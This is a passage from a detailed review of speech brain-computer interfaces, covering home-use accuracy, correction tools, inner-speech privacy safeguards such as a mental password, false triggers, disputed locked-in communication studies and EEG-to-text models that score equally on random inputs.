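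Harrell seems to mean that he tries a word or short phrase by itself, perhaps several times, until the right one appears. In a full sentence, the neighbouring words help the language model identify an unusual word. Without them, it may mistake a rare word for a more common one that sounds similar. If Harrell is right, the decoder does worst when he cares most about a particular word. He added that without these attempts "you will get very different data". That is probably true, but excluding them would remove the cases in which his intention was most specific.

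### Copied sentences and free conversation

When Harrell copied sentences from a screen by trying to say them aloud, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right, at about 31 words a minute. When he copied them silently, it got 96.5% right, at about 50 words a minute. The second result is more relevant to his daily life, where he now mostly speaks silently.

The choice makes sense, since silent speech gives him about 48 correct words a minute instead of 30, even with the extra errors. In the *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' questions and the team's answers, the researchers suggest that Harrell probably moves his mouth and tongue more strongly and precisely when he vocalises. This would produce a clearer signal, which would explain why silent speech is decoded less accurately.

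Free conversation is harder to decode than either kind of copying. Harrell's sentences averaged 10.7 words. If every sentence had that length and errors fell at random, getting 53.3% of sentences perfect would imply a word accuracy of about 94%. The true accuracy is probably lower, because errors cluster and sentence lengths vary.

Card and colleagues measured errors more directly for the first eight months. They established what Harrell had meant in 925 conversational sentences from selected sessions, partly by asking him afterwards, and found a word error rate of 3.7%. If errors at that rate were spread at random, about 69% of ten-word sentences would be perfect, but Harrell marked only 52.9% of his conversational sentences as correct in the same period. The difference may arise because errors were spread more evenly across sentences than chance would predict, because his sentences were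 longer, or because of how the 925 sentences were selected. They were about 4% of what he said, and a sentence could be included only if someone could establish what he had intended, which would tend to exclude the worst failures.

The share of sentences Harrell immediately marked correct barely changed between the two reports, from 52.9% to 53.3%, although the error rate on sentences copied aloud fell from 2.5% to under 1%. The second figure includes the earlier sentences, and results did improve in the later months. But Harrell had also made the task harder by speaking faster and silently, and by often running several sentences together into one utterance. The longest utterance decoded perfectly had 215 words. Some errors came from a major bug in the software that recalibrates the speech decoder in the background, not from Harrell or the language model. The researchers found and fixed the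 bug on day 412, and accuracy in daily use rose immediately.

### Correcting a sentence

For the first seven months, Harrell could correct a wrong word only by saying the whole sentence again. The team added a correction screen on day 227 and rebuilt it twice as he used it. Peracha and colleagues measured how long each version took him and how often he marked the final sentence fully correct.

| Version | What Harrell could do | Average time | Fully correct afterwards |
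|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence list | Pick another whole sentence from the decoder's top candidates | 19 seconds | 40% |
| Two screens | Pick another sentence, or go to a separate screen to replace single words | 34 seconds | 41% |
| Combined screen | Do both in one place, add or delete words, ask for new suggestions, type a word | 62 seconds | 59% |

At 56 words a minute, he can say a ten-word sentence in about 11 seconds, so correcting it on the combined screen takes more than five times as long as saying it. Peracha and colleagues conclude that he thought the extra time worthwhile. The screen probably accounts for part of the higher success rate, but a more accurate speech decoder was introduced on day 602, two weeks before the redesign, so the sentences he then set out to correct may have contained fewer errors.

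Harrell also told the researchers that he had "been checking every time" since they explained how important it was to turn a sentence with one mistake into a fully correct one. He guessed that he succeeded in correcting a sentence completely 30% to 40% of the time. He skips sentences that he calls "completely hot garbage", in which the decoder has failed to follow his speech and the number of sounds is obviously wrong.

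The replacement words come from ModernBERT, a language model that predicts a missing word from the words on either side of it. When Harrell selects an incorrect word, the model lists words that would fit in its place. In the researchers' example, the decoder prints "hello how did you" and he changes "did" to "are". Almost any language model would suggest "are", but it would be much less likely to suggest a friend's surname, an invented nickname or the unexpected word a joke depends on. The first language model also tends to miss those words, so the list is least useful for the errors that autocomplete pressure causes.

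The logs are consistent with this. Harrell marked 76% of sentences fully correct when he typed the word himself on the on-screen keyboard, and 65% when he added or deleted words or asked for new suggestions. Some of the gap may reflect his choices, because he might be more willing to type a word out when it is the only thing left to fix. Still, the keyboard, which bypasses the language model, had the best result. He used word-level editing for 91.2% of the sentences he corrected successfully, taking an average of 46 seconds each. For the other 8.8%, which were shorter, he picked a whole alternative sentence, which took 18 seconds.

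In all, Harrell made 23,566 sentences "correct" by editing them, changing about 1.3 words in each. Success rates of 40% to 59% imply that he opened the correction screen roughly 40,000 to 59,000 times and gave up on at least 16,000 sentences after trying to fix them. Peracha and colleagues point out that a conversation often doesn't need every word. Harrell can leave a sentence as it is when the other person has understood.

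Giving up on a sentence also deprives the decoder of training data. The decoder keeps training on Harrell's speech, but in free conversation it learns only from sentences he has confirmed as correct. It therefore gets the fewest chances to learn the words it handles badly, unless he takes the trouble to correct them or they come up in a copying session.

### Text decoded while he slept

The system logged 3,714 "sentences" while Harrell was, by the researchers' estimate, very tired or asleep. The software sometimes detected attempted speech when he wasn't trying to speak, and because its language models can output only words, it turned his brain activity into what the team calls nonsense sentences. These made up 2.6% of the 143,078 sentences that the researchers could classify, and at least five occurred on 37% of days.

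The team inferred Harrell's state mainly from the eye tracker, classing him as tired or asleep if it had recorded no gaze for two minutes or more. He nearly always operates the interface with his eyes while awake, and he normally rates each sentence, so if a sentence was decoded with neither gaze nor rating, he probably wasn't paying attention to the screen. In a separate session, the researchers observed him awake, trying to fall asleep, sleepy and asleep, and found that the average power of his brain signals differed between these states. They describe the eye-tracker rule as a simple heuristic, and they did not record his brain waves as a sleep laboratory would.

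The count could be wrong in either direction. Harrell told the team that he turns off the rating buttons three or four times a week, sometimes because he has moved his chair out of the eye tracker's range to be comfortable. Anything he said from there would have counted as sleep, and a sentence decoded a minute after he dozed off would have counted as alert.

A speech detector's accuracy in a test on an awake person is weak evidence of its accuracy during the rest of the day. In 2024 Card and colleagues reported that the software wrongly detected speech in fewer than 1% of cases, but they tested it while Harrell was awake and copying sentences. At home the system has run for up to 19 hours at a stretch. The detector looks for brain activity that usually accompanies attempted speech, and it has no separate evidence that he wants to tell anyone anything. At night that activity can occur when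 he doesn't want to say anything.

In this system the practical harm was probably small, because Harrell decides when to have a sentence read aloud, so the words would have stayed on the screen. But anyone who came into the room could have read them as his. The system also saved the recordings unless he had switched on privacy mode. And if the software doesn't filter out such text, the text could enter the context that the language model uses for his first sentence after waking.

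The sleep analysis also included a measurement that might be useful while Harrell is awake. To estimate decoding quality without knowing what he meant, the researchers compared the phonemes the neural network produced with those in the final sentence. A large gap means the language model had to change a lot to produce a plausible sentence. On the day they plotted, the gap tended to be larger when his brain signals were weaker. The system could calculate this gap for every sentence and display it beside the text as a rough warning, so Harrell would know which sentences to read twice. It would miss some dangerous errors, such as printing "leave" for "live", because the words differ by only one vowel and the gap would hardly change.

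### The controls and when they arrived

Harrell met the team's designers about twice a week, and many features began as his requests. The supplement to the study by Card and colleagues dates each change by the number of days since his operation.

| Day | Change |
|---|---|
| 281 | Carers can switch the system on and off without a researcher |
| 303 | "One word wrong" rating, at Harrell's request |
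| 462 | Privacy mode, in which the system saves no data |
| 484 | Options to disable speech detection and sentence rating, and to filter out swear words |
| 486 | Brain-controlled cursor also works on the system's own menus |
| 561 | Animation that shows when the software detects speech |
| 563 | Carers can operate the menus with an ordinary mouse |
| 565 | Full on-screen keyboard |

Harrell used the system independently for 181 days before he could speak without the researchers keeping a recording. During that time, it saved a recording of whatever he used it to say to his family, colleagues and doctors. He had agreed to take part in a research trial, and the recordings helped improve the decoder he relied on, but the other people he talked about had not agreed to any of this. Another 22 days passed before he could turn speech detection off, and 77 more before the screen clearly showed him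 that detection had started.

The team worked first on getting more words out of the system. Harrell would probably have chosen the same order, since he had volunteered partly because he was losing his voice. But a product for people outside a trial would need the privacy mode and the off switch from the first day.

Harrell can also have trouble reaching the off switch. He opens the menus with his eyes, and the eye tracker needs recalibrating if he or the monitor moves. ALS can eventually weaken eye movements too, although his had not changed during the study. He can also use the brain-controlled cursor, or his carers can use a mouse. With the mouse, another person could press any button for him, including, in principle, the ones that rate a sentence or read it aloud.

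Harrell rated his independence at 4 or 5 out of 5 while using the system, but Peracha and colleagues report the lowest possible score for his independence in setting it up.

The settings for the brain-controlled cursor are a smaller example of a maker's choices persisting. The system set click sensitivity to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, each time it started. Harrell often raised it to 0.4 when he began using the cursor and then seldom changed it again. Over 126 days his average was 0.36. Cursor speed started at 0.40, and he averaged 0.33. He could change the engineers' defaults whenever he liked, but apparently had to do so again after every restart.

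### What his ratings can establish

Only Harrell knows what he meant to say, so his ratings are better evidence about daily use than any score a researcher could calculate from the text. He also had a reason to be careful. The decoder trains on the sentences he marks as correct, and the researchers explained that approving a wrong one could make it worse. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button on less than 1% of sentences, which could still be as many as 1,800.

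His remark about skipping sentences with the wrong number of phonemes is also reassuring, because it suggests that he compares the text with what he tried to say, sound by sound, rather than only checking whether it reads well. A person who sees a fluent sentence close to his own may accept it as his own, and experimenters have studied how readily people do this with a machine's output. When he has edited a sentence, the ratings don't show whether he got the exact word he wanted or a near-synonym from the list.

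The data are most limited for the speech where mistakes may matter most. Harrell sometimes turns off sentence rating in emergencies, when he needs to talk quickly. He estimates that he turns it off, for comfort or urgency, for under 1% of his sentences. The researchers could not analyse what he said in privacy mode. They have also withheld the transcripts and brain recordings of his independent use to protect his privacy, which is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check whether names, jokes or refusals are decoded wrongly more often than other speech.

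The ratings also don't measure whether anyone understood him. A sentence rated "mostly correct" might be clear to his wife but not to a new nurse. The team has spoken informally with his carers and describes them as very happy with the system, but the carers are not enrolled in the trial, so the researchers were not authorised to publish those conversations.

A reviewer asked whether the team had tried to measure the accuracy of Harrell's ratings. The researchers replied that they could not reasonably ask him about every imperfect sentence. Copied sentences would allow a partial check. The researchers could show him a sentence, hide it, let him attempt it and then ask him to rate the result as he does at home. Because they would know the intended words, they could measure how often he overlooked errors and whether he missed fluent ones more often than clumsy ones. The test would take little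 extra time, since he already copies sentences for the benchmark sessions. It would not cover sentences he words only as he says them, because he has no earlier version to compare with the screen.

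## Inner speech experiments and the password that switches decoding on

Harrell's decoder prints words when he tries to speak, which takes effort even when he moves only his face. Decoding inner speech would spare him that effort, but it would also remove the best evidence that he wants anyone to know what he is saying, since many people talk to themselves silently for much of the day. Kunz and colleagues compared inner with attempted speech, measured how much inner speech an implant can pick up, and then tested two ways of keeping it private.

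### Four participants and seven words

Kunz and colleagues worked with Bennett, Harrell and two other participants in the BrainGate2 trial, T16 and T17. T16 is a 52-year-old woman who had a brainstem stroke about 19 years before she enrolled. T17 is a 33-year-old man with ALS who depends on a ventilator and can voluntarily move only his eyes.

The participants tried to say each of seven short English words aloud, including "ban", "though" and "were". They also mimed each word, said it silently in three ways (one was to imagine moving the mouth), listened to a recording of it and read it. A simple classifier was then used to identify the word from half a second of brain activity, where chance accuracy is 14.3%. It correctly identified 97.9% of the words Bennett tried to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined mouthing. For T16, it was more accurate with words she heard (92.1%) than with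 words she tried to say (80.0%).

The researchers treated the activity for each word as a point in a space with 128 coordinates, two for each of the 64 electrodes in an array. In that space, the seven imagined words had the same arrangement as the seven attempted words but were closer together. Bennett's imagined words lay about half as far apart as her attempted ones.

If size were the only difference, a firmly imagined word might look like a weakly attempted one. The first experiments couldn't rule this out. Kunz and colleagues had recorded each task in a separate block, and average readings drift over a session, so any other difference between tasks might have been drift. They therefore repeated the test with attempted and imagined words in random order. The centre of the seven attempted words lay well away from the centre of the seven imagined ones. The team calls the direction from one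 centre to the other the "motor-intent" dimension.

In all four people, the shift along this dimension was at least comparable in size to the differences between words. When the researchers subtracted it from the recordings, a classifier still recognised the words about as well, but it more often confused trying to say a word with imagining it. T17's recordings also contained the shift, although his mouth doesn't move whether he tries to say a word or imagines it. The shift therefore seems to mark the attempt to speak, whether or not the muscles respond.

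### Decoding imagined sentences

Bennett, Harrell and T16 then used inner speech to produce whole sentences in real time. The researchers trained each decoder on up to an hour of imagined sentences plus older recordings of attempted speech. Each participant chose a style of inner speech, and Harrell eventually settled on imagining that he was moving his mouth and a well-known actor's voice was coming out.

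With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was 14% for Harrell, 24% for Bennett and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, error rates for Harrell and T16 ranged from 26% to 54% across three sessions of 15 to 29 sentences each. Harrell's decoder for attempted speech had got only one word in forty wrong with a vocabulary of the same size. All three participants still preferred inner speech because it was less work and looked more natural to other people. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* concludes that reliable communication by freely imagined speech has not yet been established.

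In another test, which matters more for privacy, the researchers took decoders they had trained only on attempted speech and ran them on recordings of inner speech. All three performed above chance, though Bennett's produced many extra and repeated words. A company could therefore build a device that partly decodes inner speech without intending to.

### Recall, counting and prompted thoughts

Participants in those sessions said sentences to themselves on request. To test whether an implant also picks up unprompted inner speech, Kunz and colleagues gave Bennett a memory task that didn't mention words. She saw three arrows, remembered them and then moved a joystick in the same directions. During the pause before she moved, a classifier could identify the first, second and third arrows with above-chance accuracy. It failed when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she had to copy a drawing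 of three lines, which people can remember as a picture. The signal was stronger when the team told her to remember the arrows in words than when they told her to picture them. She had probably been saying something like "up, right, up" to herself. T16 showed a weaker version of the effect, and only after the cue to move.

Harrell and T16 also counted shapes of a given colour in a crowded grid, with 10 to 20 to find each time. An ordinary language model could have produced the count by itself, following "four, five" with "six", so the researchers used one that knew only the numbers one to twenty and ignored what had come before. The decoded numbers still rose as the count went on, so the trend must have come from the brain signals. With the normal large-vocabulary model, however, the decoder printed an average of only 0.45 number words per count for Harrell and 2.0 for T16, so a reader could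 hardly have told that anyone was counting.

The last task came closest to private thought. The researchers asked the same two people either to think about something such as a favourite film quotation or to clear their minds. The decoder produced an average of 22.3 words for Harrell's verbal thoughts and 5.8 when he tried to clear his mind. For T16 the figures were 9.3 and 4.6. Most of the output was gibberish, and the words decoded while they tried to clear their minds resemble the sentences that Harrell's home system logged while he slept.

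Kunz and colleagues didn't publish the text, partly for privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it matched what the participants had thought. More data won't easily remove that doubt. Jain (2026) points out in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* that a person's spontaneous inner monologue has no transcript to pair with recordings. Jain used silent reading as a substitute and found that decoding from scalp recordings improved steadily across about 49 hours of one person's data, with no sign of levelling off.

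### Training the decoder to treat inner speech as silence

Kunz and colleagues designed one safeguard for people who communicate by attempted speech. They recorded each participant attempting and imagining the same sentences. They labelled the attempted sentences with their phonemes, as usual, and gave each imagined sentence the single label "silence". The network then learned to output phonemes for attempted speech and nothing for imagined speech, presumably with help from the motor-intent signal.

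When the researchers tested this on held-out recordings, the network decoded attempted speech about as accurately as before and stayed mostly silent during inner speech. They counted any output other than silence as a failure. They have not tried the method in real time. The test was also fairly easy, because the imagined sentences used a 50-word vocabulary and the participants produced them on cue, as they had in training. Nobody has shown that the network would stay silent during counting, half-formed phrases or a song stuck in someone's head.

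This protection requires the user to record inner speech for the training, and it prevents them from using inner speech to communicate. The method also leaves the recordings unchanged, so if the system stores them, someone else could train a second network on the same signals without the "silence" labels.

### The password

For people who want to communicate by inner speech, the researchers built a system that stays locked until the user silently says "chittychittybangbang". They chose this phrase because its distinctive sequence of sounds rarely comes up by accident. They added it to the dictionary and retrained the phoneme network on sentences that began with it. The software then suppressed all output unless the language model detected the phrase.

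Bennett tested the password system with 40 sentences, presenting each once with a cue to think the password first and once without. The system behaved correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%). Even if it never unlocked by mistake in the 40 trials without the password, the true rate of false unlocking could be as high as about 7%.

The researchers also gave the language model a 50% prior probability that a sentence would begin with the password, which matched the trials. At home, a user would think the password before only a small fraction of the day's inner speech, so a 50% prior would make false unlocking too easy. Lowering it would make the system miss more real passwords.

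After unlocking, the decoder got 43.45% of words wrong on a 50-word vocabulary. In Bennett's earlier inner-speech session, which had no password, the error rate was 24%, but that session took place more than a year before, so the password may not explain the difference. The password does add six syllables before each message.

While the system is locked, it shows no text, but it still has to turn brain activity into phonemes and check them for the password, much as a smart speaker listens for its name. Yang and colleagues separate three decisions that could easily be confused here: when decoding starts, when a message goes out, and what the system keeps. The password controls only the release of text, so if the device also saved its recordings, a thought that never reached the screen could still be on a disk.

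Each trial ended with its sentence, so the test didn't cover what happens after the message. A woman might unlock the system to tell her sister "do come on Sunday" and then think "but leave the dog at home". Both are inner speech, so the motor-intent dimension can't separate them, and the password has already switched decoding on. The software could lock again after a pause, but people don't reliably pause between a message and the next thought. A second phrase could switch decoding off, if she remembered it before the thought came. Showing her the text for approval before the voice reads it out would protect her on the telephone, but not when her sister is beside her and can read the monitor.

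Khajehnejad and colleagues ask for reliable deactivation as well as activation, and for separate permissions for attempted speech, inner speech, text, audio, stored conversations and cloud processing. Few designers have implemented these controls. *BrainWhisperer* (2026) still lists mental passwords as future work, although an extended version of its decoder came fourth of 466 teams in the 2025 Brain-to-Text competition.

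### False triggers from reading and listening

A user's brain also responds to other people's words. Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, studied this at UCSF in Ann and Bravo-1, the man from the 2021 trial. Of Ann's 253 surface electrodes, 42 became active whether she was reading, listening or trying to speak, as did 4 of Bravo-1's 128.

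The researchers removed their safeguards and reran the recordings of long stretches in which neither person tried to speak. A detector trained only on speech attempts then triggered falsely as often as every 27.2 seconds for Ann, a rate of about 130 times an hour, and every 180 seconds for Bravo-1.

The full system adds two protections. The speech detector is trained on listening (and, for Ann, reading) as well as attempts to speak. A second network then examines about four seconds of activity around each detected attempt and passes it on only if the estimated probability of attempted speech is above 0.65. With both in place, Ann and Bravo-1 read articles and listened to podcasts for a total of 63.2 minutes without a false trigger. Bravo-1 also silently recalled memories for six minutes without one. The only false trigger in the tests came from a laugh. The system still detected 95.6% of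 Bravo-1's real attempts and 98.0% of Ann's.

The evidence is good for reading and listening, but the tests were short. There were no false triggers in 63 minutes, but the true rate could still be nearly three an hour, which would be a nuisance over a whole day. The decoder also had a vocabulary of only ten words, although the detector did about as well on recordings with larger vocabularies.

The extra check can cause a delay, which hardly mattered in this system because the word classifier had to wait more than three seconds anyway. In a faster system, the check would add a second or two. Bravo-1 said he would accept that delay everywhere. Ann would accept it for a work presentation, but for informal conversation she strongly preferred an immediate voice that sometimes spoke by mistake. An engineer who set the same threshold for everybody would therefore override one of their preferences.

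Silva and colleagues could not decode which words either person was reading, and they could decode what Ann heard only from her temporal lobe, which processes sound. A false trigger in their system would therefore print unrelated words rather than the podcast. Kunz and colleagues, however, could identify most of the words T16 heard, using electrodes inside her cortex. If hearing a word produces activity like that of thinking it, a visitor who said the password "chitty chitty bang bang" aloud might unlock somebody's implant. Bennett's 80 trials didn't include that test, which would be easy to run.

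### Decoding meaning from blood flow

All these systems decode the sounds or movements of words. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that decodes meaning instead. It uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain and needs a large scanner. A language model generates possible continuations of the text, another model predicts the brain activity each would cause, and the decoder keeps those that best fit the scan. The output gives the gist of a story in different words.

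The decoder needed up to 15 hours of scans from a willing person lying still, and it produced unintelligible text for people it had not trained on, according to UT Austin. Doctrow's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* reports that volunteers could also stop the decoder from reproducing a story they were hearing by naming or imagining animals, or by silently telling themselves a different story. These tests also suggest that the text depended on the brain and that the language model did not simply invent it.

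In *The Capacity of Thought*, Suvakovic and Grant-Richards (2026) built an fMRI decoder around the language model Llama 3.2. It picked the right passage out of 100 candidates 42.86% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 1%. The score barely changed when they replaced the brain data with zeros, which shows why that control is useful.

Resistance offers only limited protection. The volunteers knew when the decoder was running, and people can't keep up a distraction such as naming animals all day. Silently telling another story may only change what the decoder reveals, because it can also produce text from imagined stories. The decoder also needs less training than before. In 2025 Tang and Huth adapted it to new people using about an hour of scans taken while those people watched short silent films. They did this by learning to convert a new person's brain activity into that of someone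 on whom the decoder was already trained. Airhart (2025), in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, reports that the decoder still needs cooperation and that thinking of something else still spoils the result.

*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of decoders that reconstruct mental images, points out that the less data a method needs from a person, the less that person has to agree to. It adds that people can't easily contest a decoder's account of a scene they imagined, because there is no outside record to check it against. A decoded thought is hard to contest for the same reason.

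### Signals that carry an intention to communicate

In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns in Neural Speech‐Decoding Research*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) argue that the privacy risk depends on where in the brain a decoder gets its signal. A bilingual speaker of English and Chinese has one concept of a woman but two words for it, which need different mouth movements. Activity in the brain's meaning network should be much the same in both languages, while activity in speech motor cortex should differ. Some motor neurons are only two connections away from the muscles, and they usually become strongly active only when somebody tries to speak. The meaning network is also active when somebody watches a film or daydreams. Signals from neurons close to the muscles therefore usually carry communicative intent, but signals from the meaning network don't necessarily.

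Sankaran and Chiong reject a rule that would allow motor decoders and ban the rest, partly because some people have damage to the speech motor cortex itself, from a stroke, some forms of ALS or a progressive loss of language. A decoder of movement may have too little to work with in these people, so the ban would remove their most likely route to speech. *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* supports the hope that such a route exists. The study decoded concepts from fMRI scans of people who had lost language after a stroke, and found no detectable link between accuracy and the severity of the loss. It included only six people with aphasia, though, so it could easily have missed a real link.

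The other reason, for which they cite Kunz and colleagues, is that motor cortex is less safe than the simple rule assumes. A ban on semantic decoding would leave inner speech exposed to the decoders it still allowed.

The middle of the chain is harder to classify. Wandelt, Bjånes and colleagues (2024), in *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, recorded from an area further back in the brain that handles the sounds of words. They identified in real time which of eight words a person was silently saying, with 79% accuracy for one participant and 23% for another, where chance was 12.5%. Two of the words were invented, so the area was probably encoding sound as well as meaning. Sankaran and Chiong say it is not yet clear whether signals at such intermediate stages reliably show that a person wants to communicate.

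They suggest that reporters ask whether researchers tried their decoder on brain activity the person did not mean to share. Kunz, Silva and their colleagues did try theirs on such activity.

### Slips, rehearsals and swearing

Slips of the tongue, which Sankaran and Chiong raise, show that an intention to communicate can be clear while its content is not. Suppose a man wants the salt but tries to say "pass the sugar". He means to speak and to ask for salt, but he doesn't mean the word "sugar". A perfect motor decoder would print "sugar". That may be acceptable, since he would have made the same mistake with his own voice, and his wife would probably hand him the salt anyway. A decoder of meaning might print "salt", which is the message he intended but not the word he tried to say. A language model could also correct the slip, but only because the corrected sentence is more common.

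Rehearsal is a harder case for the motor rule. Someone preparing to tell a son about a diagnosis may go over the sentence several times before saying it. The message is for the son, but not yet, and perhaps not in those words. Silva and colleagues found that Ann's shared electrodes helped to identify a word while she was preparing to say it, before the cue to speak, so information about planned speech is available close to the motor output before the person speaks. The motor-intent signal might keep a silent rehearsal off the screen, although Kunz and colleagues measured it with single words on cue. If the person rehearses by mouthing the sentence, the decoder will treat the practice as actual speech.

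A decoder could mistake silent swearing for attempted speech, even when the person doesn't move. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* reports that these areas are more active the louder inner speech feels, so a furious silent curse may look more like an attempt to speak than a calm thought does. It might still lack the separate shift in activity that marks an attempt, but no one has tested angry inner speech in this way.

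A muttered curse is the clearest exception to the motor rule. If Harrell mouths a swear word at a frozen computer, he has attempted speech, so silence training would not block it and an accurate decoder would print it. He cannot say it under his breath, because anyone looking at the monitor can read it.

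## Decoded messages whose source was in doubt

When Harrell's decoder prints something odd, he can mark it as wrong by looking at a button. A person who has lost all movement can object only through the decoder, so if it makes up an answer, nobody else in the room will know. Researchers have run into this problem with completely paralysed patients, and with programs that turned scalp recordings into fluent text but, in later tests, did about as well when given random numbers.

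### Yes and no answers from people who cannot move

Late in ALS, a person on a ventilator can lose all voluntary movement, usually that of the eyes last. This is called the completely locked-in state. *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* points out that doctors can hardly establish whether someone in this state is conscious.

In *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (January 2017), Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues reported yes/no answers from four people with ALS, two completely locked in and two close to it. The team used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the skull to track oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface. The patients heard statements they knew to be true or false, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", and thought "yes" or "no". A classifier learned to separate the two, and the team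 then asked open questions. The team reported that more than 70% of answers were correct.

The senior researcher, Niels Birbaumer, drew large conclusions. On the journal's blog, PLOS reported overwhelmingly positive answers to questions about quality of life, and quoted his hope that "more patients will decide for life" when they need a ventilator to breathe. At 70% accuracy, three answers in ten would be wrong. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer would raise the accuracy to about 84%, if the errors were independent. But repetition helps only if the classifier is picking up the patient's answer. A classifier biased towards "yes" for some other reason would keep producing that answer however often the question was repeated.

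Martin Spüler, then at the same university in Tübingen, reanalysed the published recordings in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). Using a similar classifier, he got 49.4% of answers right, where chance would give 50%. The result was not significantly better than chance on any of the 42 days.

Spüler also found why the original statistics had shown a difference between "yes" and "no". The device recorded from 20 positions on the head, called channels. The team averaged each channel over all the trials and sessions, then compared the "yes" averages with the "no" averages. The channels are highly correlated, so their averages differed little from one another, but the test treated them as 20 independent measurements. Almost any accidental difference would then look significant. Spüler checked this by assigning the trials to "yes" and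 "no" at random, so that no real difference could exist. The original method still found a significant difference in all ten random shuffles. When he kept the variation between sessions in the calculation, the difference disappeared for every patient.

Spüler could not repeat the classification exactly because the published data were incomplete and the paper left out details of the classifier. He also could not explain the live results above 70%. He showed that the published recordings do not support the claim, but not that the patients never answered. He also rejected another group's claim of communication with completely locked-in patients, which was based on ten trials. Flipping a coin would get at least eight of ten yes/no questions right about once in 18 attempts.

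Spüler had alleged misconduct in April 2018. In *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), the German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, found that Chaudhary and Birbaumer had not filmed all the sessions, although their paper described complete recordings. They had also analysed individual patients' data only in summary form and left out a lot of data without making this clear. The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three. That October, the journal warned readers in an *Expression of Concern* (2019), citing the university's finding that data had been chosen selectively. In December, the journal's editors withdrew the paper in *Retraction* (2019) and the reply to Spüler in a second *Retraction* (2019). The researchers refused to sign either notice, and Birbaumer told Scientific American that he stood by his studies.

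The DFG did not rule on whether completely locked-in people can communicate. Birbaumer sued the DFG, and they settled in 2022. The court made no final finding on the misconduct, and the sanctions ended on 1 January 2023. The DFG (2022) rejected Birbaumer's statement that he had won the case and that the retraction would have to be lifted.

### A man who spelled by changing a tone

While the lawsuit was still running, Chaudhary, Vlachos, Birbaumer and colleagues published *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (2022). The patient was a man born in 1985 who had lost his speech to ALS in 2015. While he could still move his eyes, he used them to agree to an implant, and a family judge approved the operation. In March 2019 surgeons implanted two 64-electrode arrays in parts of his brain that control movement.

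When the researchers asked him to imagine moving his hand, tongue or feet, they found no consistent signal. On day 86 they tried letting him hear his own brain activity instead. Software turned the firing rate of neurons near a few electrodes into a tone between 120 and 480 hertz, and he learned to raise the tone for "yes" and lower it for "no". A synthetic voice then offered him groups of letters, then single letters, and he accepted or refused each one.

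From day 106 he could spell, at an average of 1.08 characters a minute. At that rate "I want to leave here" would take more than 18 minutes. He asked for socks, soup, a beer and a loud album by the band Tool, and told his four-year-old son that he loved him.

Chaudhary and colleagues checked his control in several ways. Each day began with target tones for him to match, so the researchers knew the right response. In the blocks just before spelling, he got 86.6% of 5,700 trials right, and he normally went on to spell only after reaching 80%. On his first three days of spelling, he copied his own name, his wife's and his son's. The team also asked him questions whose answers he presumably knew.

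The results were still uneven. He tried to spell on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44. Choosing the third letter in the third group took six correct answers in a row, which he would manage only about 42% of the time at 86.6% accuracy per answer. Three people rated the text independently, but all three had co-written the study. They could accept a phrase with spelling mistakes or missing letters if the family or an experimenter agreed on its meaning. This made it easier to see meaning that wasn't there, especially in short phrases. Outside raters who saw only the strings of letters would have been a better check.

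Wishful interpretation can't explain "why cant you leave the system on", which he spelled on day 461. Random answers would have produced meaningless strings of letters, and discarding the 63 bad days would not have turned the rest into sentences. His spelling mistakes also suggest that software wasn't correcting the text towards likely German, because it would have prevented errors such as "jetwzt" for "jetzt" ("now").

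Someone who knew German and English therefore chose these letters. The experimenters selected the electrodes, adjusted the thresholds, started and stopped each session, and could watch the phrase appear on a screen. This gave them some influence over what the system recorded. But to choose the letters, they would have had to change the man's firing rate, or the software's reading of it, at the right moment hundreds of times. The evidence that he wrote the messages is much stronger than any in the 2017 paper. A relative could have removed most of the remaining doubt by telling him a word to spell while the experimenters were out of the room, but Chaudhary and colleagues report no such test.

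The published record of his spelling ends in June 2020. *Completely locked in man uses brain computer interface to communicate*, a 2022 statement from the Wyss Center, the Geneva institute that took part, says the study had run for more than two years. Birbaumer and others discussed the case again in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues, 2024), but added no new data. They don't know what the man did mentally to change the tone, and can't rule out that he imagined moving his eyes.

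He is not the only reported case. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* describes three people with ALS who, over 27 months, used a system that measured the brain's response to flickering lights. One became completely locked in during the study and could still answer yes/no questions, which is less surprising because that person had already learned the system.

### Sentences from scalp recordings and from random numbers

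Other researchers have tried to translate EEG directly into sentences, usually with recordings from ZuCo, a public collection made while volunteers read film reviews and Wikipedia articles. In a typical system, one network turns the EEG into input for a language model, which writes the sentence one word at a time.

In many of the published tests, the researchers gave the language model the correct previous words at each step instead of the words it had produced. This is called teacher forcing, and it is a normal way to train a model, but it makes a test misleading because nobody has the correct words in real use. Suppose a volunteer reads "I want to leave here" and the program guesses "go" after "I want to". The tester counts one error, then replaces "go" with "leave" before the program guesses the next word. The mistake cannot spread, and "here" is now an easy guess for anyone who knows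 English.

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested a widely copied system with and without this help, and with random numbers replacing the EEG in training, testing or both. The table gives the results for a version built on the language model BART. The score is roughly the percentage of the program's words that also occur in the true sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Given the correct previous words | Given only its own words |
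|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Random numbers | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Random numbers | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Random numbers | Random numbers | 39.7 | 14.2 |

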